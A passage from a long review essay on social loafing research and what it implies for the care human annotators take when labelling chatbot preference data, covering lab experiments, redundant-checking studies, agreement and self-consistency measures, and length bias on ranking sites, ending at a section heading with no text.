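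Williams and Steven Karau reported the opposite reaction in 1991. In their first experiment, students listed as many uses as they could for a pair of scissors, putting each idea in their own box or a common one. Students who generally trusted other people produced less for the common box, while distrustful students produced more. In the second experiment, an actor posing as a student set expectations directly by remarking, while the experimenter was out of the room, either that he would work hard or that he did not plan to. Students who heard that he did not plan to work hard worked harder in the group than alone. Williams and Karau called this social compensation.

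Their third experiment helps reconcile the two findings. It varied whether the partner claimed to be good or bad at the task and whether the task seemed important. In one version, a serious researcher described the task as a measure of intelligence, while in the other, a casual student said she was running the study to make up an unfinished course. People compensated for a weak partner only when the task seemed important. Kerr's air-pump task gave participants little reason to care about the result, and a partner who could work but would not may also have annoyed them more than one who lacked ability.

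An annotator who thinks that a safety dataset will protect the public, and that the other annotators are careless, may try to make up for them by reading more closely than someone working alone. An annotator who sees the job as clicking through other people's chatbot conversations for money has much less reason to do so.

Other experiments reduced loafing without making individual contributions visible. In a study by Shepperd and Rex Wright, students listing uses for an object loafed when they pooled their ideas, but not when a good group total would let them all leave early and skip a tedious memory task. Students at a secretarial school typed more slowly when their output was pooled with that of randomly chosen classmates, but tended to type faster when it was pooled with that of friends. Students thinking up arguments about a proposed final exam also wrote more when the exam would apply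 to them than when it would apply to another university or to students six years later.

### Averages over many experiments

In 1993, Karau and Williams combined 78 studies in a meta-analysis. On average, people put in 0.44 standard deviations less effort when working collectively than when working alone. If effort follows a bell curve, a typical person in a group tries harder than only about a third of people working alone. The difference depended especially on whether anyone could evaluate individual contributions, how well people expected their co-workers to perform, how meaningful the task was, and the culture the participants came from.

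To explain the pattern, Karau and Williams proposed the Collective Effort Model. It treats effort as the product of a chain of beliefs, each of which has to hold for a person to try hard:

1. Trying harder will improve my own performance.
2. My better performance will improve the group's performance.
3. A better group performance will bring the group a better outcome.
4. A better outcome for the group will bring something to me.
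5. I value what it will bring.

People working alone need only hold the first belief, see some link between their performance and a reward, and want that reward. Working in a group adds more links between effort and reward, and any of them can break. Kerr and Bruun's dispensable students lacked the second belief, and the students with no chance of leaving early lacked the fourth. Because the beliefs multiply together, strengthening one does little if another is close to zero.

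For an annotator on a flat wage, the first and third links may well hold, since careful reading can improve a label and better data can improve a product. Pooling weakens the second link, and the flat wage mostly breaks the fourth. The model also allows for rewards other than money, including pride in the work or loyalty to a group, and these presumably motivate the annotators who stay careful under such conditions.

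A later meta-analysis by Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, found instead that teamwork had no overall effect on effort. It combined 622 comparisons between individual work and teamwork, covering 320,632 people or performances. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. People worked harder in some teams and less hard in others, depending on how dispensable their contribution was, whether they could compare themselves with teammates, and whether anyone could evaluate their work. The meaningfulness of the task made no reliable difference, contrary to what Torka and colleagues predicted and to the 1993 result.

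The two averages are less contradictory than they seem. Researchers had usually studied either gains or losses of motivation in teams, according to TU Dortmund's *Teamarbeit und Motivation* (2021). The new analysis combined both kinds of study, so its average depends on how many of each psychologists happened to run. The list of conditions is more useful for annotation, where most of them are unfavourable. A pooled preference label is usually dispensable and hard to evaluate, and the annotator rarely sees how others are doing.

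Torka and colleagues also compared what people did with what they reported. People who worked harder in a team reported it, but people who worked less hard did not. They may not have noticed, or may not have wanted to admit it. Either way, a survey asking annotators whether pooling makes them less careful would probably understate the problem.

Results from outside the laboratory are more encouraging. *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, by Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, reanalysed 302,576 performances by swimmers in individual and relay races and found evidence that being on a team made swimmers try harder. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue, from this and other field studies, that psychologists came to regard loafing as almost inevitable partly because they relied heavily on laboratory experiments. But relay swimmers are watched and timed individually,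 and their teammates lose if they slow down. None of this is true of annotators, so the laboratory's anonymous groups may be the better comparison.

*Effort And Performance* compared individuals with two kinds of group. Group members who shared an outcome but could not communicate cut their effort significantly. Groups whose members could talk did better than both the silent groups and the individuals, and performed as well as their best member would have done alone. Annotators who judge the same item separately are in the same position as the silent groups. Developers usually prefer to keep them separate because votes carry more information when voters have not influenced one another.

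The evidence that social loafing exists is stronger than the evidence for how large it is. Different laboratories have found the effect, in tasks as different as pulling ropes and solving mazes. But the classic experiments were small, with six groups of shouters in one case and 36 rope-pullers in another. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published than small studies that find nothing, so an average drawn from them may be too high. *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a teaching chapter by Schimmel and Daniel from an open-science project, bases its case for lost motivation on the blindfold study of 1974 and the theories that followed it, not on any large modern replication.

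### From students to paid annotators

Ingham's students received course credit for turning up, and there is no sign that they earned more by pulling harder. Annotators on an hourly wage are in a similar position, except that they can lose the project and the income if the vendor catches them being careless, while the students had nothing to lose. That threat should keep annotators more careful than the students, provided they believe the vendor can detect carelessness. If they don't, the student experiments may be a fair guide to the direction of the effect.

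Duration is a larger difference. A pull lasted up to six seconds and a shout five, with rests in between, while an annotator may compare long responses for hours a day over several weeks. A student can stay polite and willing for one session, but an annotator has more time to become bored and tired, and to learn what the vendor checks. However, some annotators develop professional pride or come to enjoy the work, which strangers who meet once for an experiment have no time to do.

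The students also had experimenters in the room and the other group members sitting a metre away. An annotator at home has no such audience, whether working alone or contributing to a pool. If the experimenter's presence kept solo shouters loud, solo annotators may already put in less effort than solo shouters did, leaving less for pooling to reduce.

Steiner distinguished maximising tasks, in which more is better, from optimising tasks, in which the aim is to be accurate. Rope pulling and shouting are maximising tasks, while preference annotation is an optimising task. Effort in a maximising task shows directly in the output, but in preference annotation, extra care may not change the answer to an easy comparison and may still lead to the wrong choice on a hard one.

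The percentages therefore do not convert into commitment rates. The men who imagined five others shouting with them shouted somewhat less hard each time, whereas η describes raters who give each item either full care or none. Someone who reads each pair a quarter less thoroughly might make almost no extra mistakes, or might miss the kind of fluent error that the developer hired people to catch. Only experiments in which people judge or inspect something can show whether pooling lowers accuracy enough to cancel the benefit of extra votes.

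## Experiments on people who judge or inspect together

Psychologists can directly measure how loudly people shout or how hard they pull a rope, but not how much effort they put into a judgment. In studies of group judgment, they have to infer effort from what people report, how long they take, where they look or how often they are right. Accuracy matters most to a developer, but it is the hardest of these to measure when opinions can reasonably differ, so several of the experiments closest to annotation rely on weaker evidence.

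### Sharing an evaluation

Petty, Harkins, Williams and Latané (1977), in *The Effects of Group Size on Cognitive Effort and Evaluation*, asked students to evaluate a poem and an editorial. Students who believed they shared the job reported putting in less mental effort than those who believed they were the only evaluator.

Self-reports are a weak measure of effort, because students who know they are one of many may think the experimenter expects them to have tried less. But *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives* (Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco, 2002) reports that group members in the shouting experiments of 1981 overestimated their effort and underestimated their responsibility. In the paper's own experiment, 122 students worked in groups of two to eight and then divided 100 points of responsibility among the members. Each person's share fell in proportion to group size.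 That is nearly inevitable when the points must add up to 100, and the researchers did not measure effort.

Petty, Harkins and Williams (1980) used a better test in *The Effects of Group Diffusion of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes*, varying the quality of the arguments that students had to evaluate. A close reader should approve of strong arguments and dismiss weak ones, so the gap between the two ratings shows how much of the content the reader took in. Sharing the evaluation made students worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. They rated the strong arguments less favourably than sole evaluators did, and the weak ones more favourably.

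The coin-flip model likewise predicts that careless preference labeling narrows the gap between good and bad responses but does not reverse it. A developer who only wants to know which response is better could tolerate this, but one training a reward model also needs to know the size of the gap.

A third approach is to infer from people's ratings how they reached them. In *Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985), students rated job descriptions that each had several attributes. The researchers then fitted mathematical models to each student's ratings. A linear model, for example, treats a rating as a weighted sum of the job's attributes, so an attribute the student ignored gets a weight near zero.

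In the first experiment, with 23 men, those who believed they shared responsibility rated fewer jobs and used simpler strategies. In the second, with 41 men and women, sole judges used more of the available information, and a linear model predicted their ratings better. Both samples are small, but the method is attractive for preference data because it needs no correct answer. It has to measure both how much information annotators use and how predictable their ratings are, because an annotator who always picks the longer response is perfectly predictable but uses only one piece of information. The choices of an annotator who flips a coin can't be predicted from anything in the responses.

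Some people seem to need no supervision for this kind of work. Shepperd describes a 1985 experiment by Petty, John Cacioppo and Jeff Kasmer on people who enjoy effortful thinking. When their work was pooled, they put more effort into a mental task than other people did, and as much as people working individually. On a physical task they put in less effort than the others. A vendor might therefore get more careful labels by hiring people who like close reading, although people who enjoy an hour-long puzzle may not enjoy comparing hundreds of pairs of refund emails.

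### Harder items and separate assignments

If people loaf because others can do the work for them, they should loaf less on work that others would find difficult or have not been assigned. Harkins and Petty tested both predictions in *Effects of Task Difficulty and Task Uniqueness on Social Loafing* (1982). In the first experiment, as Shepperd reports, students listed uses for either a knife, an easy task, or a detached doorknob, a hard one. Students given the knife listed fewer uses when their ideas were anonymous than when the experimenters could identify them, but students given the doorknob did equally well either way.

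One objection is that a doorknob has so few uses that there is little room for loafing to appear. Harkins and Petty argued against this explanation, and Shepperd finds their argument compelling. In a later experiment, *Increasing Productivity Through Social Structure*, Barefoot, Wiggins and colleagues (1985) gave students a knife and a shoebox as easy objects, and a doorknob and a burned-out light bulb as hard ones. The students produced far more ideas for the easy objects but, unlike in the earlier work, difficulty did not change the amount of loafing.

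If Harkins and Petty are right, annotators will loaf mainly on easy comparisons, where it does the least damage. But they may also loaf on hard comparisons that they mistake for easy ones, since a fluent answer with one false step in the middle looks easy to anyone who skims it.

Another of the 1982 experiments more closely resembled inspection work. Students watched a television screen divided into quarters and had to detect signals. Some believed that three other people were watching the same quarter, and others that they alone were responsible for theirs. The experimenters also told students that their individual responses were either identifiable or anonymous. Errors rose only when students were anonymous and also believed that others were watching the same quarter.

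For annotation, this suggests that redundant labelling is riskier than pooling itself. An annotator who provides the only label for an item is like the student with a separate quarter of the screen, even if that label is then pooled with five million others. However, Shepperd notes that unusual or challenging work may be more rewarding in itself, so the students may have paid attention because they liked having their own part of the screen.

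Barefoot and colleagues also removed redundancy, with a less encouraging result. Their participants came from a panel of 100 undergraduates whom the University of North Carolina paid to attend weekly sessions at computer terminals. In one task, the students made as many words as they could from the letters of a longer word, sometimes for an individual score and sometimes for a group average. When nothing suggested that the others had a different word, students found 10% fewer words and spent 15% less time working for the group average than for an individual score.

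In the second version, each group member received a different word made of the same letters, such as MARBLE, RAMBLE or AMBLER, and knew that nobody else in the group had it. Students still spent 6% less time on the group's word, but the number of words they found no longer fell reliably. The smaller gap suggests redundancy was part of the problem, but the comparison is imperfect because the second version came later, used other words and offered some students a $3 bonus for a top score. The bonus had no consistent effect on loafing.

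In both versions, students found words at about the same rate whether they worked for themselves or the group, but they gave up sooner when working for the group. An annotator can likewise stop reading halfway through a long response. This does no harm if the second half repeats the first, but the annotator will miss any error near the end.

### Groups connected by computer

Barefoot's panel resembles a pool of annotators in several ways. Its members received money for turning up, whatever effort they made, came back week after week, and mostly worked at a terminal without seeing the people who supposedly shared the task. The results varied a great deal from task to task:

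| Task | Measure | Alone | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tones, either all alone or all with a partner | Average miscount | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Counting some tones alone and others with a partner at the same time | Average miscount | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Listing uses for objects | Uses listed | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Listing uses for objects | Seconds spent | 280 | 269 |
| Making words, no mention of different words | Seconds spent | 651 | 550 |
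| Making words, each member given a different word | Seconds spent | 480 | 451 |
| Rating other people's ideas | Average rating out of 10 | 5.83 | 5.84 |

*Results from Barefoot and colleagues. The last row averages over two groups of judges, weighted by their size.*

The tone-counting task tested the attention of pairs of students in the same room. Each student heard three streams of rapid tones through headphones, one on the left, one on the right and one that seemed to come from the middle, and had to count the middle stream and one of the others. Students made fewer mistakes when a partner was counting the same tones than when they worked alone. On other trials, a student had sole charge of the tones on one side and shared the middle tones with the partner. Students made more mistakes on the shared tones in these trials.

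This suggests that people favour their own work when they have to divide their attention between it and shared work, and that they do not necessarily try less hard in company. An annotator with both solo and shared items in the queue might likewise favour the solo ones. Another possible explanation is that the shared tones on the mixed trials, which were always the middle ones, were harder to count.

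The restaurant task looked more like a preference comparison. Students chose among five fictitious restaurants by opening cells in a table that gave each one's price, type of food, service, atmosphere and taste. In one session they chose alone. In another, a week earlier or later, they believed that two other people were also choosing and that the computer would combine the three answers. The researchers recorded how many cells each student opened, how many they reopened, how long they searched and how evenly they covered the five attributes.

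Sharing the decision made no difference to any of these measures. The students spent about five minutes on the task and opened two-thirds of the cells, and about half of them opened every cell. Barefoot and colleagues suspected that the table was too small to tempt anyone into a shortcut, which is plausible because 25 short facts take little reading. Two long chatbot responses take more, and raters don't have to click on each paragraph to reveal it.

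Another experiment in the series is the closest in this literature to annotation. Students rated the creativity of ideas that other panel members had produced, on a scale from 1 to 10. For half the ideas, the computer told them they were the only judge. For the other half, it told them that five other people would judge the same ideas and that the final score would be the average of all six ratings. In fact, each idea had two judges.

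The results were inconclusive. One group of 39 judges rated a standard set of ideas when they believed they were alone and a second set when they believed they were sharing the task. Their ratings averaged 5.87 alone and 5.57 shared. Another 46 judges rated the second set alone and the first set shared, with averages of 5.80 and 6.07. Both groups rated the first set higher, so its ideas may simply have been better. Averaged over all 85 judges, ratings in the two conditions were almost identical.

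The average rating would have been a poor measure of effort anyway, because a careless judge may be generous or harsh. Barefoot and colleagues also compared how widely each judge's ratings varied, reasoning that someone who pays little attention will give everything a similar score. The difference in spread also depended on which ideas the students judged and in what order. And a judge who typed random numbers would have seemed discriminating, because the ratings would have varied widely. The experiment therefore does not show whether sharing made the judges careless.

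### Two people checking the same thing

Airlines, factories and hospitals often have a second person repeat a check, for the same reason that developers buy several labels per item. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Helene Cymek studied people who had to watch an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner with the same duty. People with a partner put in less effort, measured by how often they checked the system, so the second monitor added much less protection than one working independently should.

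Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the partner with a robot in *Lean Back or Lean In?* They asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half inspected boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The pictures were blurred except where the participant moved the mouse, so the mouse's path recorded which areas each person examined and for how long.

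People who worked with the robot examined about as much of the boards as people who worked alone, took about as long, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and responsibility. But the robot missed five defects late in the task, and people working with it found an average of 3.3 of them, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Those working with the robot had looked in the right places but had apparently paid less attention to what was there.

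A vendor that monitored annotators by time on the page or by scrolling would have rated the two groups of inspectors as equally diligent. The participants' own reports would not have helped to distinguish the groups either.

A drop from 4.2 to 3.3 of five defects lowers the detection rate from 84% to 66%. Suppose that two people inspect the same board independently and that a defect counts as found if either reports it. At 84% each, they would find 97% of the defects. If each makes less effort because of the other and finds only 66%, together they would find 88%, barely more than the 84% one person finds working alone. Inattention does more harm under a majority vote, because one attentive annotator can't outvote two inattentive ones.

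It is uncertain how far the result applies to human partners. The participants had good reason to trust the robot because they had watched it mark many defects correctly before it failed. People might rely less on a stranger whose record they had not seen. The study is also small, and the difference appeared on only five defects. The closest parallel in annotation is probably a person reviewing labels that a language model suggested.

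A hospital study provides evidence from real work, although it did not measure effort directly. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. Required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. When a check was optional and nurses chose to do one, the odds of an error were 29% lower.

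Loafing could explain the difference, since a compulsory check easily becomes a formality. But the observers found that only 36 of the 3,563 required checks were independent. In nearly all the rest, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the answer, such as the dose they had just worked out. The second nurse could then repeat the first's mistake even when trying hard. The study also could not randomise who checked what, and the nurses who chose to do an optional check may have been more careful to begin with.

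*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass and colleagues, 2018), a small trial in a simulated hospital setting, was more favourable to double-checking. The researchers planted two errors for nurses to find, a wrong dose and a wrong vial. About a tenth of the nurses in the single-check group noticed the wrong dose, compared with a third of those who double-checked. Just over half of the single-check group noticed the wrong vial, as did all of the double-check group. The trial measured accuracy, but the nurses knew they were in a study, and the sample was too small to give precise estimates.

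A second judgement can therefore help, at least when both people know someone is watching. Keeping annotators' answers separate protects against copied mistakes, but it doesn't stop an annotator who skims because two other people have the same item.

### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have told paid annotators how many other people would label the same item and then measured how carefully they worked. Barefoot's experiment on creativity judges came closest, but the judges were students rating short lists of ideas, and it had no reliable measure of care.

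A better experiment would randomly assign annotators to be the only judge of each item, one of three, or one of nine, and tell them which. They would all see the same pairs of responses and receive the same hourly wage. The researchers would collect the number of labels they had described, so they would not have to deceive anyone. They would tell half of the annotators in each condition that an expert would review a sample of their work, and the other half that nobody would. This design would separate social loafing, where effort falls as the panel grows, from shirking, where effort falls without review.

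Most pairs would be ordinary, but some would need a defensible right answer. For these, the researchers could pair a good response with a copy that has a serious error near the end, where only someone who read that far would notice it. They would also record reading time, mainly to learn whether it falls with accuracy or stays the same, as it did with the circuit boards. The work should last for weeks, as commercial annotation often does.

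Such an experiment would need only about 250 annotators, or about 42 in each of the six conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% between any two conditions. This assumes that each annotator judges 20 of the planted pairs and that answers from the same person are mildly correlated, at 0.1. Detecting a fall to 75% would take nearly four times as many annotators.

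It makes sense to look for the larger fall first, because a majority vote of three is no more accurate than one careful annotator once individual accuracy drops to about 71%. The researchers could also check this directly by combining the votes of real panels of three and comparing the results with those of the annotators who judged alone. That comparison would include any errors that panel members shared, which the voting calculation leaves out.

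## Signs of low effort in preference datasets

Until someone runs such an experiment, the labels annotators have already produced are the most direct evidence of how carefully they work. A careless annotator might contradict other people or their own earlier answers, favour long or tidy responses, or answer too fast to have read anything, though careful annotators do some of these things too.

### How often annotators agree

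In 2022 Anthropic released a large set of comparisons between chatbot responses. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Wu had 50 online workers judge pairs from the same dataset, and they matched the existing labels 56% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was higher in *TaP* (2025), which describes an automated way to produce preference data. Its human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 randomly chosen items.

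Because guesses also match sometimes, researchers often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, but it is hard to interpret when nearly every answer is the same. On one set of judgements in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. Both chose one particular answer so often that they would have agreed 97.77% of the time by chance, so kappa was about −0.01.

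A low figure on either measure can result from low effort or from real disagreement among careful readers, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose two annotators agree on 63% of the items they both judge. In the coin-flip model, this happens if both always judge with care and each item divides careful readers about 75 to 25. It also happens if careful readers never disagree, but both annotators judge only half the items with care and flip a coin for the rest.

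Careless annotators can also have high agreement, since two people who always choose the longer response will agree every time. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, so annotators who copied their answers from chatbots might look more reliable than those who read the responses themselves.

Annotators can disagree a great deal even when they are careful. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four computer science students who were keen on the subject, gave them unlimited time and answered their questions. The students judged responses to open-ended prompts, such as how to improve the education system, on five qualities including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, so a developer who dismissed annotators for this much disagreement would have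 dismissed all four students.

Some disagreement among annotators comes from confusion that better instructions can remove. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, reports that the share of items on which three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75% with improved instructions.

### When the format changes the answer

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a paper for the COMEDI workshop on disagreement in annotation, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the annotators or the format of the task. They took 720 items from Anthropic's dataset and trained 33 computer science students for an hour. Two students judged each item, and each did so twice, at different times and in different formats. In one format they scored each response from 1 to 5, and in the other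 they compared two responses and could say that neither was better.

The format made little difference to overall agreement. Students made the same choice 59% of the time when comparing responses (kappa 0.40), and 54% of the time when the researchers inferred their choices from the scores (kappa 0.38). But the students disagreed on different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' answers were at least three points apart, and the ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 25%. They concluded that few items are ambiguous in themselves, and that difficulty depends more on the format.

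Students also often contradicted themselves. Their choices in the two formats matched 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when comparing responses. The researchers took this as a sign that the formats measure somewhat different things. However, no student judged an item twice in the same format, so some of the mismatch could come from unsure or careless students, whose answers would vary between sessions even if the format stayed the same.

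Dsouza and Kovatchev varied the annotators by having language models label the same items. The models mostly agreed with each other, and the items they disagreed on had less than 7% overlap with the items that divided people. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, but the result is a reason for caution about using a model's uncertainty to predict where people will struggle.

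Dropping the ambiguous items raised agreement in the comparison format from 59% to 67%. This isn't evidence of better data, because removing the items people disagreed on most raises agreement whatever caused the disagreement.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

An annotator who answers the same question differently on two occasions cannot be expressing a minority view both times. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses out of 100, and some scored the same response more than once. For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 online workers rate from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer each of 150 prompts. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts, on which people were likely to disagree.

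Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of at least 15 points between the two ratings as a contradiction. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs, or 36%, were contradictory. PRISM's overall rate is uncertain because their main table gives 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, while an appendix gives 24,138 of 43,933, or 55%, at the same similarity threshold.

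In 44 of the PRISM contradictions, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers sorted these by hand, classing 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

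The researchers sorted the contradictions by what they thought people could plausibly care about. They saw no basis for a preference about greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 contradictions on such items as non-attitudes. But someone who moved the slider without reading would produce the same scores, so some of the 25 may reflect carelessness.

PluriHarms had no exact repeats, so the researchers compared prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. On three such pairs, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

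Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention cannot explain all of this, because annotators who passed attention checks still contradicted themselves. The checks in PluriHarms were three items with instructions to give a rating within a stated range, and eight of 108 people failed at least one. Someone who passed noticed three unusual instructions but may still have skimmed the other prompts.

### What a consistency filter removes

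To test whether inconsistency biases results, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each PluriHarms annotator. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then compared this with random sets of the same person's ratings:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance in random sets of the same size

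A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most annotators' average ratio was lower. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. The researchers concluded that inconsistency is systematic, because errors equally likely in either direction would have left the two halves with the same average. Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

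Random clicking could still produce this pattern. Ratings chosen at random between 0 and 100 average about 50, so careless annotators will seem lenient whenever careful ones average higher.

The paper's detailed results support smaller effects than its headline claim that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by about 13 points. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reversed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on another 11 prompts, and the 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. The shift in mean ratings is the 13.2-point gap between the halves, so removing one half would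 move the overall mean by only 6.6 points.

Even an 11% change would matter for safety training, but it might not be an improvement. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how dangerous their prompts were, so a wide spread of ratings within a theme can reflect close reading. An annotator who sees no harm in asking how locks work, but great harm in asking how to burgle a house, will have a high ratio. The filter would remove this annotator and keep a less discerning one who rates anything connected with crime at 90 and so has a low ratio.

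The filter would also remove real opinions. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones, although these traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Since traits barely predict inconsistency, the filter would not exclude any of these groups entirely, but it would leave lenient people under-represented. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

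A filter based on exact repeats would be fairer to people with unusual views, who can give the same unusual answer twice. It would still penalise people who find a comparison close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

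*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that many annotators may have no preference on some items, but datasets seldom let them say so. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose neither response 20% of the time. If an interface had forced them to choose, they might have answered those items roughly at random. In the coin-flip model, a fully careful annotator would then seem to have a commitment rate of 0.8.

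An annotator's fluent explanation of a choice is weak evidence that the preference was considered. Wu secretly showed people the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen, and asked why it was better. People failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials. One person had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Explanations for swapped choices were as long as those for genuine ones and took as long to write. This doesn't show that the original choices were careless, since people had good reason to trust the label.

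### Length, formatting and reading time

People who compare chatbots often prefer the longer answer. For *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had visitors at an AI conference and online compare eleven models without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner.

Better models may also write longer answers, so the researchers added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula. In the first round of voting, lists and bold text clearly helped, while the effect of length was uncertain. In the second round, length clearly helped. If two models were otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer would have won about 60% of the votes. On Arena, the public leaderboard, the figure was 56% in 2024, and formatting had almost no effect. Neither analysis included a term for confident tone, so any advantage it gives remains in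 the ratings.

Labellers who favour longer answers may be taking a shortcut, but they may also sincerely prefer them, because a longer answer may contain more useful detail. Hurry alone cannot explain the preference in this study, since the researchers counted a vote only if the person had enough time to read both answers.

That check and others removed 394 of 1,685 ordinary votes (23%) in the first round. Yet voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off topic. Someone who skims can easily spot an off-topic answer, so attention checks catch only severe carelessness. Checking reading times catches more, but a person can take long enough and still miss things, as the circuit-board inspectors did.

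### Careless votes on public sites

Arena's visitors are not paid, so strictly speaking they cannot shirk, but they have even less reason than annotators to take care. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a visitor to the site, then called Chatbot Arena, writes a prompt, sees two anonymous answers, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". Visitors come for free use of the models, which they get however carelessly they vote.

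Zhao and colleagues simulated careless voting on about 55,000 public votes from the site. They assumed the existing votes were sound, replaced some with random ones, and tracked how three of the 64 ranked models moved. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. With 1%, only one moved, by two places. The researchers had no way to estimate how many real votes are careless.

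Random votes have little effect on any one comparison. If a model wins 60% of careful votes against a rival, replacing 10% of those votes with random ones lowers its share to 59%. This can change the order of models that are nearly tied or have few votes, but it seldom puts a weak model above a much stronger one.

Removing far fewer votes can change the top position if they are the most influential ones. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for such votes. Removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, the second-place model had lost to one ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

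This result does not measure careless voting, because the researchers chose the most damaging votes, and a random pair would almost never have the same effect. They also found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking of NBA teams, even though game results don't depend on votes. Rankings are fragile mainly when the leaders are nearly tied.

Some sites look for bad voters by comparing their votes with everyone else's. *3D Arena* (2025), which ranks generators of three-dimensional objects, flagged 31 of 8,096 logged-in users because their votes strayed far from the consensus. A threshold this strict will miss most people who vote carelessly a few times, but it could catch a frequent voter with unusual taste.

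### Separating the causes

Low effort, fatigue, confusion and non-attitudes leave overlapping traces in the labels. The table gives the pattern one would expect from each.

| Sign in the data | Low effort | Fatigue | Confusion about the task | Non-attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with other annotators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes answer when an item repeats | Yes, unless using a shortcut | Mostly late in a session | Less often, if the misreading is stable | Yes |
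| Favours long or tidy responses | Often | Often | If they seem to be what the developer wants | Often |
| Answers too fast to have read | Often | Sometimes | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Fails attention checks | If severe | If severe | If the check is unclear | Seldom |

Developers could separate these causes better if they released more than the final choices. Annotator IDs and repeated items would together distinguish stable disagreement, which may be a minority view or a consistent misunderstanding, from answers that change at random. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets mostly lack such repeats. Reading times would help explain the unstable answers. An annotator who changes their mind after reading both responses at length may have no settled view, whereas someone who takes four seconds over two long responses has probably not read them.

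Recording the order of items and the times of breaks would help identify fatigue, which should build up during a session and ease after a rest. A "no preference" button would let annotators without a view say so, although careless ones might press it to save time.

Researchers also need the original votes and the exact responses people saw. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, drew on a public voting site that rejected votes cast too quickly. Because the site had not published its vote log, the researchers could not rebuild the ratings or resolve a discrepancy between two vote counts. Older votes also lacked a record of which outputs people compared, so nobody could check whether length or formatting influenced those votes.

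Records of when a developer introduced checks or changed the pay would also be useful, because these changes should affect how much effort annotators make but mostly not whether they are confused or lack an opinion.

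## Reports from the annotation industry

Data companies hold many of the records that public datasets lack, such as working times and screenshots of annotators' computers, but seldom publish them. Outsiders know about effort in commercial annotation in 2025 and 2026 mostly from journalists, leaked documents, company statements and a trade union's survey. These sources show much about how and why annotators shirk, but little about how many do.

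### From the AI developer to the annotator

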